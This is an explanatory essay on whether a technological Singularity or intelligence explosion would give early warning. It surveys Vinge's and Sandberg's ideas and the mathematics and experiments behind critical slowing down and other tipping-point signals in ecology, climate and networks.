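# Would a technological Singularity give early warning? Tipping-point signals in social and technological change

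## What the Singularity would be, and what would count as a warning

The technological Singularity is a hypothesised rapid transition, driven by technology, after which past trends no longer describe human affairs. The idea goes back to a 1950s conversation that the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled in his 1958 tribute to a fellow mathematician, John von Neumann. It concerned technical progress that seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race". In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism, which he called an intelligence explosion. A machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a superior successor, which could do the same. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, combined the two ideas in 1983 and set them out at length in 1993.

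The word is now used well outside science fiction. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) quotes Elon Musk saying in February 2025 that "we are on the event horizon of the singularity", and Sam Altman of OpenAI saying four months later that we were past the event horizon. Researchers often prefer Good's narrower term, "intelligence explosion". *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses it for an acceleration, driven by AI itself, that compresses years of advances in AI into months or less.

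Whether people could see a Singularity coming is a separate question from whether it will happen. Some systems fluctuate more widely and recover more slowly from disturbances before they shift abruptly. If the Singularity were a shift of that kind, measuring similar changes might provide a warning. But the term "Singularity" covers several kinds of event, and a sign that precedes one kind may not precede another.

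### Vinge's symptoms

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued that the Singularity would be caused by the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, whether in computers, networks, people closely coupled to machines or biologically enhanced people. He wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He expected to see "symptoms" first. Automation would take over higher and higher-level jobs, until only a small and shrinking elite did truly productive work. Ideas would also spread faster. Vinge wrote that his ideas had once taken decades to enter the culture and now seemed to take about eighteen months, though he allowed that he might just be losing his imagination with age.

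These symptoms are weak evidence of a coming Singularity, because less radical technological change would produce them too. Office software can displace skilled clerks, and the web can speed up the spread of ideas, even if no superhuman intelligence is coming.

Vinge did not expect the symptoms to reveal when the runaway would start. He wrote that the event that sets it off "will likely be unexpected", perhaps even to the researchers involved, whom he imagined protesting that they had only been tweaking some parameters. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, distinguished a soft takeoff, which lasts years and whose beginning and end people might dispute, from a hard takeoff, which might last less than 100 hours and come "without obvious precursors". Later in the same notes, he wrote that a hard takeoff would have precursors, but of the kind that come before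 an avalanche or an earthquake. The two statements are consistent, because people can watch snow build up on a slope for weeks and know that it is dangerous without knowing when it will slide. Vinge (2010) used the image again, writing that developments from year to year looked to him like "not a trend, but an avalanche".

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, wrote in *IEEE Spectrum*'s special report *The Singularity* (2008) that the Singularity would be "a period, not an event", with machines growing gradually more intelligent from one generation to the next. In the same issue, Vinge imagined a research group running an experiment that "finally gets things right" and the world changing within hours, in a passage quoted in Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge's Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum*. He conceded that if humanity and its networks together became the superhuman entity, people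 might argue about whether a Singularity had taken place. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) discusses whether anyone inside an intelligence explosion could feel it if everything sped up uniformly.

Vinge was more exact about the signs that no Singularity is coming. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge (2005) warned against trend extrapolation, "however sophisticated", although his own dates rested largely on the trend in computer hardware. He advised his audience to draw up several scenarios and watch for symptoms of each. He had already described one such scenario in 1993. If the brain was far more powerful than most experts believed, or if the philosophical critics of machine intelligence were right, hardware performance curves would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate increasingly complex design work.

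*What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007) describes, in order, how progress could stall. Human engineers still have to write software, and ambitious software projects fail more and more spectacularly. Buyers lose interest in faster chips that nobody can exploit, so manufacturers slow their schedules. Moore's law, the decades-long exponential improvement in chips, then fails even though no physical barrier is in sight. Data storage and other simple, regular structures stagnate last.

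This list is better than the list of symptoms because it specifies a cause and a sequence, so it can turn out wrong, and it largely has. Vinge judged in 2010 that hardware was still on course, and Chan and colleagues report that by 2026 AI was producing most of the code at the firms that develop it. This removes one reason to expect no Singularity, but it doesn't indicate when one would happen.

### States, feedback and thresholds

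Mathematicians describe a changing system by its state, the numbers that specify its condition at a given moment, and by a rule for how the state changes. For the vegetation of a dry region, the state might be a single number *x*, the share of the ground that plants cover. The rule then has the form d*x*/d*t* = *f*(*x*), which means the present cover determines how fast the cover grows or shrinks. An equilibrium is a value *x*\* at which growth and loss cancel, so *f*(*x*\*) = 0. It is stable if the cover returns to *x*\* after a small displacement.

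Negative feedback pushes a system back toward its earlier state. After a dry year thins the plants, each survivor has more water, and the cover regrows. Positive feedback amplifies a change, as when bare soil holds less rain, so fewer seedlings survive and more soil is left bare. Both operate at once, and a threshold is the point beyond which positive feedback outweighs negative feedback. *Illusions of Criticality* (2024) gives the example of the Sahel, where vegetation loss beyond a critical level brings a rapid and often irreversible shift to desert.

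A gradual change, such as a slowly drying climate, can weaken a system's stable state until that state no longer exists. A random disturbance, such as a severe drought, can also push the system across a threshold while its stable state is still intact. *Ruelle–Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems* (2026) classifies abrupt transitions along these lines. The difference matters for warning because a system takes longer to recover from small disturbances as its equilibrium weakens, a pattern called critical slowing down, whereas a single very large disturbance can cause a transition without any such slowing beforehand.

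All of this assumes that the system has a state it returns to, and a quantity that simply grows has none. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) starts from the equation d*A*/d*t* = *kA*, where *A* measures the capability of AI systems and *k* is a constant. More capability brings faster gains, and because nothing opposes this positive feedback, *A* grows exponentially. With a braking term, the equation becomes d*A*/d*t* = *kA* − *kA*²/*K*, and *A* levels off at a ceiling *K*, tracing a logistic curve, or S-curve. When *A* is one hundredth of *K*, the braking term reduces growth by only one per cent, so an early observer would have great trouble telling which of the two curves the data followed.

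### Nine meanings of one word

How much of this applies to the Singularity depends on what a writer means by the term. In *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2010), Sandberg found nine meanings in use and complained that authors, including Vinge, mix them. Seven of the nine imply a particular kind of motion, and these seven fall into five groups.

| Kind of motion | Sandberg's meanings | What an observer might see beforehand |
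|---|---|---|
| Steady acceleration | Accelerating change | Growth at an exponential or faster pace, with no distinct onset |
| Feedback-driven runaway | Self-improving technology; intelligence explosion; infinite progress | A loop in which each gain makes the next one larger or quicker |
| Shift between two stable regimes | Phase transition to a new form of organisation | Slower recovery and wider fluctuations in the old regime |
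| Instability from growing complexity | Complexity disaster | Crises at shorter and shorter intervals |
| Midpoint of an S-curve | Inflexion point | A percentage growth rate that is already falling |

The other two meanings are the emergence of superintelligence, which is an outcome, and the prediction horizon, beyond which nobody can foresee events from present knowledge. Several of the motions in the table could lead to either.

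The phase transition is the only meaning of "Singularity" that plainly describes the kind of event scientists developed early warning signals for, and it is also the least mathematical. Sandberg's main example is the metasystem transition, in which separate systems merge under a higher level of control, as single cells once merged into multicellular organisms. He notes that the model is largely qualitative and that the transition is undefined without a detailed account of the subsystems. Forecasters therefore have no agreed variable to measure. The closest to a numerical version is the economist Robin Hanson's reading of history as a few long eras, each with a roughly constant growth rate and a quick switch to the next. In that version, the equilibrium would be the growth rate, not the size of the economy.

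Sandberg's firmest conclusion from the models he surveyed is that even small increasing returns can produce radical growth. He suggests that finding feedback loops with increasing returns may be a way to detect a developing Singularity. Some of these models reach infinity at a finite date. Hardly anyone takes the infinity literally, and both Sandberg and Ord treat it as a sign of where the model must stop applying.

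A 2007 model of city growth by Bettencourt and colleagues, which Sandberg summarises, illustrates the complexity disaster. Larger cities produce more per head, so growth speeds up until it runs into a resource limit, and the city then collapses unless some innovation moves the limit. Each innovation delays collapse for less time than the one before it. The S-curve reading differs from the others because its Singularity is the moment when acceleration ends, by which point the percentage growth rate has dropped to half its starting value. One attempt to fit logistic curves to the history of physics put the midpoint at 1925, so this kind of Singularity may already have happened.

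Sandberg also describes a case in which steady progress would surprise people. Suppose human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises linearly, *Y* = *a* + *bt*, from a very low start. People notice small differences near their own level and overlook large ones far beneath it, so the machines' apparent intelligence might follow *e*^(*a*+*bt*) instead. Observers would see almost no progress for a long time and then a leap. Statistical tests on *Y* would find no acceleration, because *Y* rises at a constant rate. The remedy is a measure that detects progress among machines that still seem stupid.

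He also distinguished fast Singularities from slow ones, and global ones, which spread across the whole economy, from local ones, which are confined to one small group. These distinctions affect who could see a warning. A local takeoff could be well under way before it showed up in any national or worldwide data. Similarly, Chan and colleagues point out that much of the relevant data on AI research exists only within the companies that are automating it. Sandberg went further, concluding that historical trends can probably neither support nor refute an intelligence explosion or a prediction horizon. Fitting a curve to the past assumes that the process is already running on a large scale, and an intelligence explosion might not have started yet.

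### What a warning has to do

A warning sign, in the widest sense, is any observation that raises the probability that a transition is coming. Such an observation is more likely when a transition is coming than when none is, and the larger the ratio of those two likelihoods, the stronger the sign. The ratio is probably not far above one for Vinge's suggested sign, that ideas spread faster.

Early warning signals are a narrower, statistical class of warning sign. They are changes in how a series of measurements behaves, such as wider swings or slower recovery from disturbances. *Statistical physics approaches to the complex Earth system* (2020) describes a theory that the same signals should appear in a wide class of systems as a critical threshold approaches, and lists ecosystems, climate and financial markets among the systems that shift suddenly. If the theory is right, an analyst could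 use the signals without knowing the mechanism behind a shift. Other warning signs depend on understanding the mechanism. For example, the share of AI research that AI systems carry out is a useful warning only to someone who has a theory of how the feedback loop works, and it is only as reliable as that theory.

A useful warning of either sort must appear before the event, be rare when no event follows, and leave time to act. Statistical signals can fail on each count even in systems much simpler than a civilisation. *Ruelle–Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems* notes that abrupt shifts can occur with no detectable warning, that harmless transitions can also trigger the signals, and that noise whose properties change over time can look like critical slowing down. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) reports a negative result for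 the collapse of honey bee colonies.

Time to act is the hardest requirement for a runaway to meet. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) models an intelligence explosion in which improvements arrive at random, at a rate that rises with capability. Even for an observer who knows every parameter of the model, uncertainty about the remaining time does not shrink relative to the time left. If it is half a year when a year is left, it is still half a week when a week is left. The forecast therefore becomes more precise in absolute terms only as the time to act on it runs out.

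The amount of warning needed depends on the response. If a takeoff lasted 100 hours, even a perfect signal in the first hour would be worth very little. The only useful warnings would be signs, visible well before the takeoff began, that the conditions for it were in place. Chan and colleagues argue that legal and institutional safeguards can take years to establish, so governments should prepare them in advance and activate them as evidence comes in. On that view, a sign can be useful even if it doesn't show when a takeoff will happen, as long as it comes early enough and is rare enough in ordinary times to justify the expense of preparing.

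## How a system slows down before it tips

Critical slowing down occurs only when a stable state is weakening, so it applies mainly to a "Singularity" in the sense of a shift between two stable regimes. Experimenters have tested the theory on yeast, water fleas and a lake.

### The fold

The simplest equation for a system that tips is

d*x*/d*t* = *m* − *x*²

Here *x* is the state of the system and *m* is a slowly changing condition, such as the rainfall that a dry region's vegetation depends on. While *m* is positive, there are two equilibria. The one at *x* = √*m* is stable. If *x* is slightly higher, *x*² exceeds *m* and *x* falls back; if *x* is slightly lower, it rises again. The one at *x* = −√*m* is unstable, and a system that slips below it keeps falling toward some other state that the equation does not describe.

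As *m* declines, the two equilibria move toward each other until they meet at *x* = 0 when *m* reaches zero. This meeting point is a fold bifurcation. For negative *m* there is no equilibrium, so a tiny further decline in *m* produces a large change in *x*. Raising *m* slightly above zero again does not bring the system back.

To find out how quickly the system recovers, displace it from the stable equilibrium by a small amount *u*, so that *x* = √*m* + *u*. Substituting this into the equation gives

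d*u*/d*t* = −2√*m* *u* − *u*²

When *u* is small, *u*² is negligible, and the displacement shrinks exponentially at the rate 2√*m*. This recovery rate is 2 per unit of time when *m* = 1, 0.2 when *m* = 0.01, and zero at the fold. The decline is called critical slowing down.

Kuehn (2011) explains in *A Mathematical Framework for Critical Transitions* that a typical fold takes the form of this equation after a suitable change of coordinates, whether the system is a forest or an economy, so analysts can expect slowing down without knowing the mechanism. Kuehn also shows that the square root is specific to the fold. At three other common types of bifurcation, the recovery rate falls in direct proportion to the remaining distance. Before a fold, most of the slowing comes late. When *m* has fallen halfway to zero, the system still recovers at 71 per cent of its original rate.

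The gap between the two equilibria is also 2√*m*. A shock that pushes *x* down by more than this carries the system past the unstable equilibrium, so in this model the recovery rate also measures the largest shock the system can survive. In a 2009 review, *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues reported that in more realistic models the two quantities still rise and fall together, often almost in proportion.

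Researchers could test for this slowing directly by nudging the system slightly and timing its recovery. The nudge can be small enough to pose no risk of tipping the system. Scheffer and colleagues point out that such tests are impractical for most natural systems, and they would be harder still for a civilisation, so analysts usually have to rely on disturbances that happen anyway.

### From slow recovery to variance and autocorrelation

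Suppose that random shocks of strength *s* strike the system continually. Close to the equilibrium, the deviation *u* follows the equation

d*u* = −*a* *u* d*t* + *s* d*W*

where *a* is the recovery rate and d*W* stands for a stream of independent random shocks. Two effects determine the variance *V*, which is the average squared deviation. Recovery reduces it at the rate 2*aV*, and the shocks increase it at the rate *s*². It settles where the two balance, at

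*V* = *s*²/(2*a*)

Autocorrelation measures how closely each value resembles an earlier one. After a time *t*, recovery has shrunk a deviation to e^(−*at*) of its original size, and later shocks are unrelated to it, so the autocorrelation between values a time *t* apart is e^(−*at*).

If a system's recovery rate falls from 1.0 to 0.1 a year, its variance rises tenfold and its standard deviation slightly more than threefold. Its one-year autocorrelation rises from e^(−1), or 0.37, to e^(−0.1), or 0.90. The share of a shock that the system recovers from within a year falls from 63 per cent to 10 per cent.

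The table follows the same system as *m* falls toward the fold.

| Share of the distance covered | Recovery rate (per year) | Variance relative to the start | One-year autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.37 |
| 50% | 0.71 | 1.4 | 0.49 |
| 90% | 0.32 | 3.2 | 0.73 |
| 99% | 0.10 | 10.0 | 0.90 |

If conditions worsened at a steady pace for a century, the variance would rise by about 40 per cent in the first fifty years and triple between the ninetieth year and the ninety-ninth. The signal would become strong only when little time was left to act.

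Variance and autocorrelation both depend on *a*, so if *s* is constant, a fall in the recovery rate raises both. If only the size of the shocks increases, variance rises but autocorrelation doesn't change. A rise in both is therefore better evidence of slowing down than a rise in variance alone.

The variance can also fall before a transition. *Robustness of variance and autocorrelation as indicators* (*Ecology*, 2012) gives two reasons. A sluggish system responds less to rapid fluctuations in its environment, an effect the simple formula leaves out. A short record may also miss part of the slow swings typical of a system near a transition, so analysts underestimate the variance. Autocorrelation rose toward the transition in every case the study analysed, but variance rose in some of its examples from past climate shifts and fell in others.

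An analyst usually has a single series of measurements. The standard procedure is to remove the long-term trend, slide a window along what remains, and compute the variance and the autocorrelation between neighbouring values inside the window. In Scheffer and colleagues' simulation of a harvested population, raising the maximum harvest rate from 1 to 2.6 increased the standard deviation from 0.016 to 0.091 and the correlation between successive values from 0.76 to 0.90.

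### Skewness, flickering and spatial patterns

Another proposed signal comes from the *u*² term that the derivation dropped. This term slows recovery when the system is displaced toward the unstable equilibrium, where *u* is negative, and speeds it up when the system is displaced the other way. The system therefore spends more time on the side near the unstable equilibrium, and its fluctuations become lopsided, or skewed. This skewness should grow near a fold, but larger shocks can also increase it by pushing the system closer to the boundary.

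Flickering occurs when shocks are strong enough to throw the system back and forth between its present state and the alternative one before it settles in either. It appears in the data as a distribution with two peaks. Scheffer and colleagues cite evidence that the climate alternated rapidly between a cold and a warm mode before the Younger Dryas, a cold period near the end of the last ice age, ended abruptly. Flickering shows that another state exists and roughly what it is like, while slowing down shows only that the present state is weakening. It would be odd to expect flickering before a Singularity, however, because society would have to enter the new regime briefly and come back.

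Spatial signals come from comparing many places at one time. Neighbouring patches of vegetation, or markets that trade with each other, pull one another toward similar states. As each unit's own tendency to recover weakens, its neighbours' influence matters more, so the units become more alike and spatial correlation rises. A map also contains far more information than a single value, which might allow analysts to work with shorter records. But spatial signals are less universal than slowing down. In models of desert vegetation, the plants form mazes and then spots as the climate dries, while local grazing produces a different sequence. Scheffer and colleagues conclude that no single spatial pattern precedes every transition, so an analyst has to know which class of system they are studying.

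*A Generalized Spatial Measure for Resilience of Microbial Systems* describes a laboratory experiment that measured slowing down in space directly. The experimenters connected yeast populations in a line, with some cells moving between neighbours, and measured the distance from a damaged spot at which density returned to normal. This "recovery length" increased as the yeast approached collapse. The measure worked for damage with sharp edges, but the experimenters warned that it might not work where damage fades gradually across space, as it usually does outside a laboratory.

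### What the derivation takes for granted

The formulas for variance and autocorrelation hold only if the system has an equilibrium, the underlying conditions change slowly, the noise is small and steady, and the measured quantity registers the weakening. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2026), in *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify*, define slow change by comparing time scales. The shocks must come and go much faster than the system recovers, and the system must recover much faster than conditions approach the critical value.

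Slowing down itself undermines this ranking. Near a fold, the recovery time, 1/(2√*m*), gets longer while the time remaining gets shorter. If *m* falls at a constant speed *r*, the two become comparable when *m* is roughly *r*^(2/3), and after that the system can't keep up with its own equilibrium. Kuehn gives a delay of the same order on the far side of the fold, where the equilibrium has disappeared but the system hasn't yet jumped. So a fast-moving driver both makes the signal less clear and hides that the threshold has passed.

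Noise usually brings the transition forward. As the equilibria converge, smaller and smaller shocks can tip the system, so the expected wait for one shortens. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen call this a "race against the clock" because the analyst needs to collect enough data before a chance shock tips the system.

The change leading to a technological Singularity might well be too fast for the formulas to apply. Economies often take years to recover from a recession, so technology would have to take many decades to bring the present regime to its threshold, whereas most writers on the Singularity emphasise how fast the change would be. Hanson's long eras of steady growth fit best. In those eras, the signal would be that growth took longer to return to its usual rate after each war, epidemic or financial crisis.

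### Yeast, water fleas and a lake

By the time of the 2009 review, physicists and physiologists had confirmed critical slowing down in lasers and in squid nerve fibres. It was harder to test in living populations. The experiment that matches the theory most closely is by Dai, Vorselen and colleagues (2012), in *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point*. They grew budding yeast in sucrose, which yeast cells break down outside their walls, so neighbours share the resulting sugar. Cells in a sparse population get little of this help. Growth per cell was about 40 per cent higher at intermediate densities than at low ones, and this positive feedback gave the population two possible outcomes, survival or collapse.

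Each day the experimenters moved a small fraction of every population into fresh medium. A dilution factor of 750 means they kept one part in 750, so raising the factor has the same effect as raising the death rate. They started populations at many densities under eight dilution factors, which let them locate both the stable and the unstable equilibrium. At a factor of 250, every population survived. Between 500 and 1,600, dense populations survived and sparse ones died out. At higher factors, all collapsed. The experimenters had measured the fold, which is rare in this field.

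They then let at least 46 replicate populations settle at each of several dilution factors and tracked their density for five days. The standard deviation more than doubled as the fold approached, rising substantially from a dilution factor of about 1,000. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) rose more than fourfold, partly because the mean was falling. The autocorrelation time, which equals 1/*a* in the theory, went from under two days to over a week. If 1/*a* grows by a factor of 3.5, the variance formula predicts that the standard deviation will rise by a factor of 1.9, so the measurements agree reasonably well with the theory.

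Dai and colleagues also exposed populations to high salt for a day. Those at low dilution factors recovered, but those at higher factors died out, so slower recovery was associated with less capacity to survive a shock. Skewness showed no systematic change. In their simulations, a sample of this size was too small to reveal one, and skewness decreased in magnitude near the fold because both sides of the equilibrium flattened.

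Each population in this experiment stayed at a fixed dilution factor, so none moved toward the threshold. Dai, Korolev and Gore (2015), in *Relation Between Stability and Resilience Determines the Performance of Early Warning Signals*, instead worsened conditions slowly, raising the death rate in one case and reducing nutrients in another. Variation and autocorrelation increased before the collapse in both cases. But when the experimenters changed several conditions at once, the link between a population's recovery rate and the size of shock it could survive broke down. This is a serious problem for applying the signals to society, where many conditions change together.

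*Beyond Critical Slowing Down* (2026) draws the same distinction in theory, between how fast a system recovers and how easily it escapes. Between the two settings it compares, a warm state's recovery time roughly doubles while its distance from the unstable state at the boundary halves. The fold equation would give the same result, since both quantities depend on √*m*. In systems with more variables, the two need not be linked in this way.

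Even in this well-studied yeast system, the position of the threshold remains uncertain. *Rate of recovery from perturbations as a means to forecast future stability* (2018) found that populations were stable at a dilution factor of 1,400 and extinct at 1,600, and estimated the tipping point at about 1,505 by fitting a model. Close to the threshold, where there is the least room for error, random fluctuations obscure the measurements and experimenters have to observe for longer.

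Drake and Griffen (2010), in *Early warning signals of extinction in deteriorating environments*, followed populations of water fleas to extinction. Four statistical indicators showed the approaching transition as early as 110 days beforehand, or about eight generations, and two composite indices did better. The fleas may have been an easier case than an abrupt collapse would be. Dai and colleagues suggest that they probably went through a transcritical bifurcation, which has no catastrophic jump, rather than a fold. At a transcritical bifurcation, the recovery rate falls in proportion to the remaining distance. If the noise is constant, the variance has doubled by halfway to the bifurcation, compared with a rise of about 40 per cent before a fold.

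Drake and Griffen also compared what they could detect with and without reference populations kept in constant conditions. Without them, fluctuations left over from the start of the experiment made the signals harder to detect. An analyst with data on only a single deteriorating population could not easily have told those fluctuations from signs of approaching extinction.

Stephen Carpenter and colleagues tested the signals in a whole lake ecosystem and reported the results in 2011 in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*. Over three years they gradually added top predators to a lake to destabilise its food web, and monitored an adjacent lake that they left alone. Warning signals appeared in the manipulated lake more than a year before its food web had completed its transition. Both lakes had the same weather, so comparing them helped separate the effects of the predators from those of, for example,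 a warm summer that made algae fluctuate more.

However, the signals appeared while the food web was already reorganising, so they gave more than a year's warning of the end of the transition, but not necessarily of its beginning. Researchers also manipulated only one lake, so the experiment had a control but no replicates.

*Evidence for 'critical slowing down' in seagrass* (2018) describes a field experiment in Mauritania that compared seagrass at different heights on the shore as a substitute for tracking change over time. Researchers cleared patches of one and nine square metres at each height. Plants higher up dry out for longer, and they recovered six times more slowly. Even the large patches low on the shore filled in faster than the small patches high up. This is direct evidence that stress slows recovery, but no meadow collapsed during the study, so the experiment can't show how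 close the slow-recovering meadows were to tipping.

In each of these experiments, the investigators knew what was driving the change, and in all but the seagrass study they had produced it themselves. The yeast researchers could estimate variance from 46 populations living under identical conditions, while a historian has only one world and must estimate variance from successive years in which conditions were also changing. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) notes that real applications lack "replicates, controls, or hindsight", and that the resulting error rates can be severe. Scheffer and colleagues cite an analysis that found rising autocorrelation before all eight of the abrupt climate changes it examined, but the researchers had the benefit of hindsight, since they already knew that each record ended in a transition.

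The experiments show that critical slowing down can be measured in living systems as well as in mathematical models. They are much weaker evidence that someone watching a single unfamiliar system could recognise the slowdown before it tips.

### Choosing what to measure

A real system has many variables, and a fold weakens it along only one particular combination of them. The yeast experimenters could measure population density and be confident it was the right quantity. Forecasters of a Singularity have no such quantity, and recent theory suggests that measuring a poorly chosen one can hide the signal almost completely.

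Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen work out the simplest case. Their observer measures a mixture of two quantities, one of which approaches a fold while the other fluctuates steadily and has nothing to do with it. The variance of the mixture is the sum of two terms,

*V* = *A*/(4√*m*) + *B*

where *A* depends on how strongly the measurement registers the weakening direction and *B* is the constant contribution of everything else. However small *A* is, the first term eventually dominates, unless it is exactly zero. The trouble is how late this happens. Suppose an analyst raises the alarm when the variance is 50 per cent above its starting value. If *B* is zero, the alarm comes when *m* has covered 56 per cent of the distance to the fold. If *B* makes up nine tenths of the starting variance, it comes at 97 per cent. An analyst who ignored *B* would also underestimate how close the threshold was.

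The same paper analyses a system with inertia, like a ball rolling in a bowl that gradually flattens. The variance of the ball's position grows without limit, but the variance of its velocity stays the same, and the velocity shows no slowing down. Something similar can happen without inertia when analysts convert a series into year-to-year changes, as economists routinely do. For the system whose recovery rate falls from 1.0 to 0.1 a year, the variance of the level rises tenfold, while the variance of the annual changes rises by only half. The choice between studying the size of the economy and its growth rate therefore depends on which is supposed to have the equilibrium. In Hanson's version it is the growth rate, and studying year-to-year changes in the growth rate would lose most of the signal.

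According to *Predicting tipping points* (2026), a quantity may summarise a system well and clearly separate its present state from the alternative, yet show no increase in fluctuations before the system tips. World output would surely be different after a Singularity, but this alone doesn't make it the right quantity to monitor for slowing down.

Lohmann and Gottwald (2025), in *Choosing observables that capture critical slowing down before tipping points*, propose using the data to choose which quantity to track. They note that some badly chosen measurements even move in the opposite direction from the expected signal. Their method starts with a large set of observations of the whole system and links each observation to the others, with stronger links between similar ones. The analyst then models a random walker moving along the links. Some patterns in the walker's position fade quickly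 and others persist. The pattern that fades most slowly within the present state marks the direction in which the system is slowest to recover, and the analyst tracks fluctuations in that direction.

The method produced strong signals in simple models and in a high-dimensional model of the global ocean in which the Atlantic overturning circulation collapses. Lohmann and Gottwald also found that extrapolating the growing fluctuations to predict when a system will tip requires a well-chosen quantity. But their data sets typically contained about 10,000 observations. Annual statistics for modern economies go back a few centuries at best. Daily data on markets or online activity provide many more observations but cover only a few decades, which may be too short to detect signs of a slow transition.

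### Signals in networks

Societies, markets and research communities are networks, so studies of which parts of a network to monitor are more relevant here. Dakos (2014) studied ecological communities whose species depend on one another, such as plants and their pollinators, and found that specialist species are probably the best ones to monitor. Trends in slowing down also correlated strongly with the order in which species went extinct. If human systems resemble these communities, the first detectable slowing might be in narrow parts of the economy that depend on few partners, and national totals would average it out. Nobody has shown that this analogy holds.

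Theorists call the few nodes that an analyst chooses to monitor "sentinels". In *Using covariance of node states to design early warning signals*, Yu, MacLaren and Masuda (2025) found that the variance of each sentinel gave a better signal than the covariance between sentinels, a measure of how far they move together, even though the parts of a network often become more tightly linked before a transition. They scored each signal by how much it changed between a point far from the transition and a point near it, relative to its random error. In a chain of four nodes whose inner pair received far stronger shocks than the outer pair, the average variance of the two outer nodes scored 7.77, and adding their covariance lowered the score to 6.84.

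Part of the reason is that covariances are harder to estimate than variances. For two equally variable nodes with a correlation of 0.2 and 100 independent observations of each, the paper's error formula gives a typical error of about 14 per cent for a variance and about 51 per cent for the covariance. The tightening of links may therefore be real and still be a poor warning signal.

Kato and Masuda (2026), in *Early warning signals for synchronization transitions from partial observations*, asked how few nodes need to be monitored to give early warning. In their model, each node cycles at its own pace but influences its neighbours, and when that influence is strong enough the nodes synchronize. They simulated nine networks of 43 to 217 nodes and monitored only three to five nodes in each. When those nodes were well chosen, monitoring them performed nearly as well as monitoring every node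 on two measures. Nodes selected for their behaviour near the transition worked best, ahead of the most connected nodes and a random sample.

This method is hard to apply because selecting those sentinels required a record of every node at one level of coupling, and the best level was 90 per cent of the critical value. An analyst who doesn't know where the threshold lies can't know when to take that record. Kato and Masuda also tested a selection made at half the critical value, to represent an analyst who looks too early.

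Another kind of network transition more closely resembles the merging of separate systems, Sandberg's main example of a phase transition. As links or nodes accumulate, isolated clusters join until one suddenly spans much of the network. In *Early warning signals for phase transitions in networks*, Goltsev and Dorogovtsev (2026) place "observers" on randomly chosen nodes and count how many other nodes they can reach. The signal is the number of extra nodes that each additional observer brings within reach. This number is small while the clusters are small, and it rises steeply as they grow and approach the point of joining. Researchers can measure it without mapping the whole network.

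This signal depends on growing clusters, not slow recovery, so it does not require a state that the system returns to after a shock. It could in principle apply to separate AI systems, firms or research groups linking into something larger. Anyone using it would first have to decide what counts as a node and a link.

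## Sudden changes that arrive without slowing down

Some abrupt changes happen without a stable state gradually weakening first. A chance disturbance can push a system out of a healthy state, conditions can change faster than the system can adjust, or another system can tip and make it tip too, too quickly for anyone to notice it weakening. Any of these could produce a Singularity in the sense of a shift between two stable regimes. Superintelligence could also emerge through steady progress that only looks sudden.

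### Chance disturbances

Imagine a ball rolling in a landscape with two valleys, whose height at position *x* is

*U* = *x*⁴/4 − *x*²/2

The valley floors are at *x* = −1 and *x* = 1, and a hill of height 1/4 separates them at *x* = 0. Random shocks of strength *s* keep pushing the ball. It usually rolls back, at a recovery rate of 2, but eventually a run of shocks carries it over the hill, which is called a noise-induced transition.

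A formula by the physicist Hendrik Kramers gives the average wait for a crossing:

*T* = (2π/√(*ab*)) e^(2*H*/*s*²)

*H* is the height of the hill, *a* is the curvature of the valley floor (which is also the recovery rate), and *b* is the curvature of the hilltop. Here *H* = 1/4, *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, so *T* is about 4.44 × e^(1/(2*s*²)).

| Noise strength | Typical fluctuation, as a share of the distance to the hilltop | Average wait (time units) |
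|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1/8 | 13,000 |
| 0.20 | 1/10 | 1.2 million |
| 0.10 | 1/20 | 2 × 10²² |

The wait is this sensitive to noise because the ball needs several uphill pushes in a row. Ditlevsen (2015), in *Tipping points in the climate system*, estimates that the number of pushes grows in proportion to *H*/*s*². The chance of such a run shrinks exponentially with its length, like the chance of tossing only heads.

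An observer would see nothing unusual beforehand. The valley keeps its shape, so the recovery rate, the variance and the autocorrelation stay the same until the final run of pushes. A long quiet spell doesn't make a crossing more likely, either. With noise of 0.25, the chance of a crossing in the next 100 time units is about 0.75 per cent, whether the ball has been in the valley for a hundred time units or a hundred thousand. Someone who knew the landscape and the noise could therefore estimate the risk per year but not the date. Even the risk estimate would be unreliable, because mistaking noise of 0.25 for 0.20 makes the expected wait ninety times too long.

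Only growing noise would give some warning. If *s* rises from 0.20 to 0.25, the variance goes up by 56 per cent, the autocorrelation doesn't change, and the expected wait falls by a factor of ninety. A rise in variance without a rise in autocorrelation can therefore mean much greater danger, even though the stable state is not weakening.

### The dispute over the ice-age warmings

The best-known natural candidates for noise-induced transitions are the Dansgaard–Oeschger events, abrupt warmings during the last ice age. In each event, Greenland warmed within decades and then cooled over centuries or millennia. The warming was as much as 16.5 °C, according to *Early-warning signals for Dansgaard-Oeschger events in a high-resolution ice core record* (Boers, 2018).

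Ditlevsen and Johnsen (2010), in *Tipping points*, first simulated the two-valley landscape. In one run, with noise of 0.1, they tilted the landscape steadily so that the valley holding the ball would vanish after 900 time units. The ball jumped shortly before that, and both variance and autocorrelation rose beforehand, variance more clearly. In another run, they kept the landscape fixed, set the noise to 0.25, waited for a jump and examined the 900 time units before it. Neither measure gave any warning. They then calculated both measures in the same way for an ice core from northern Greenland.

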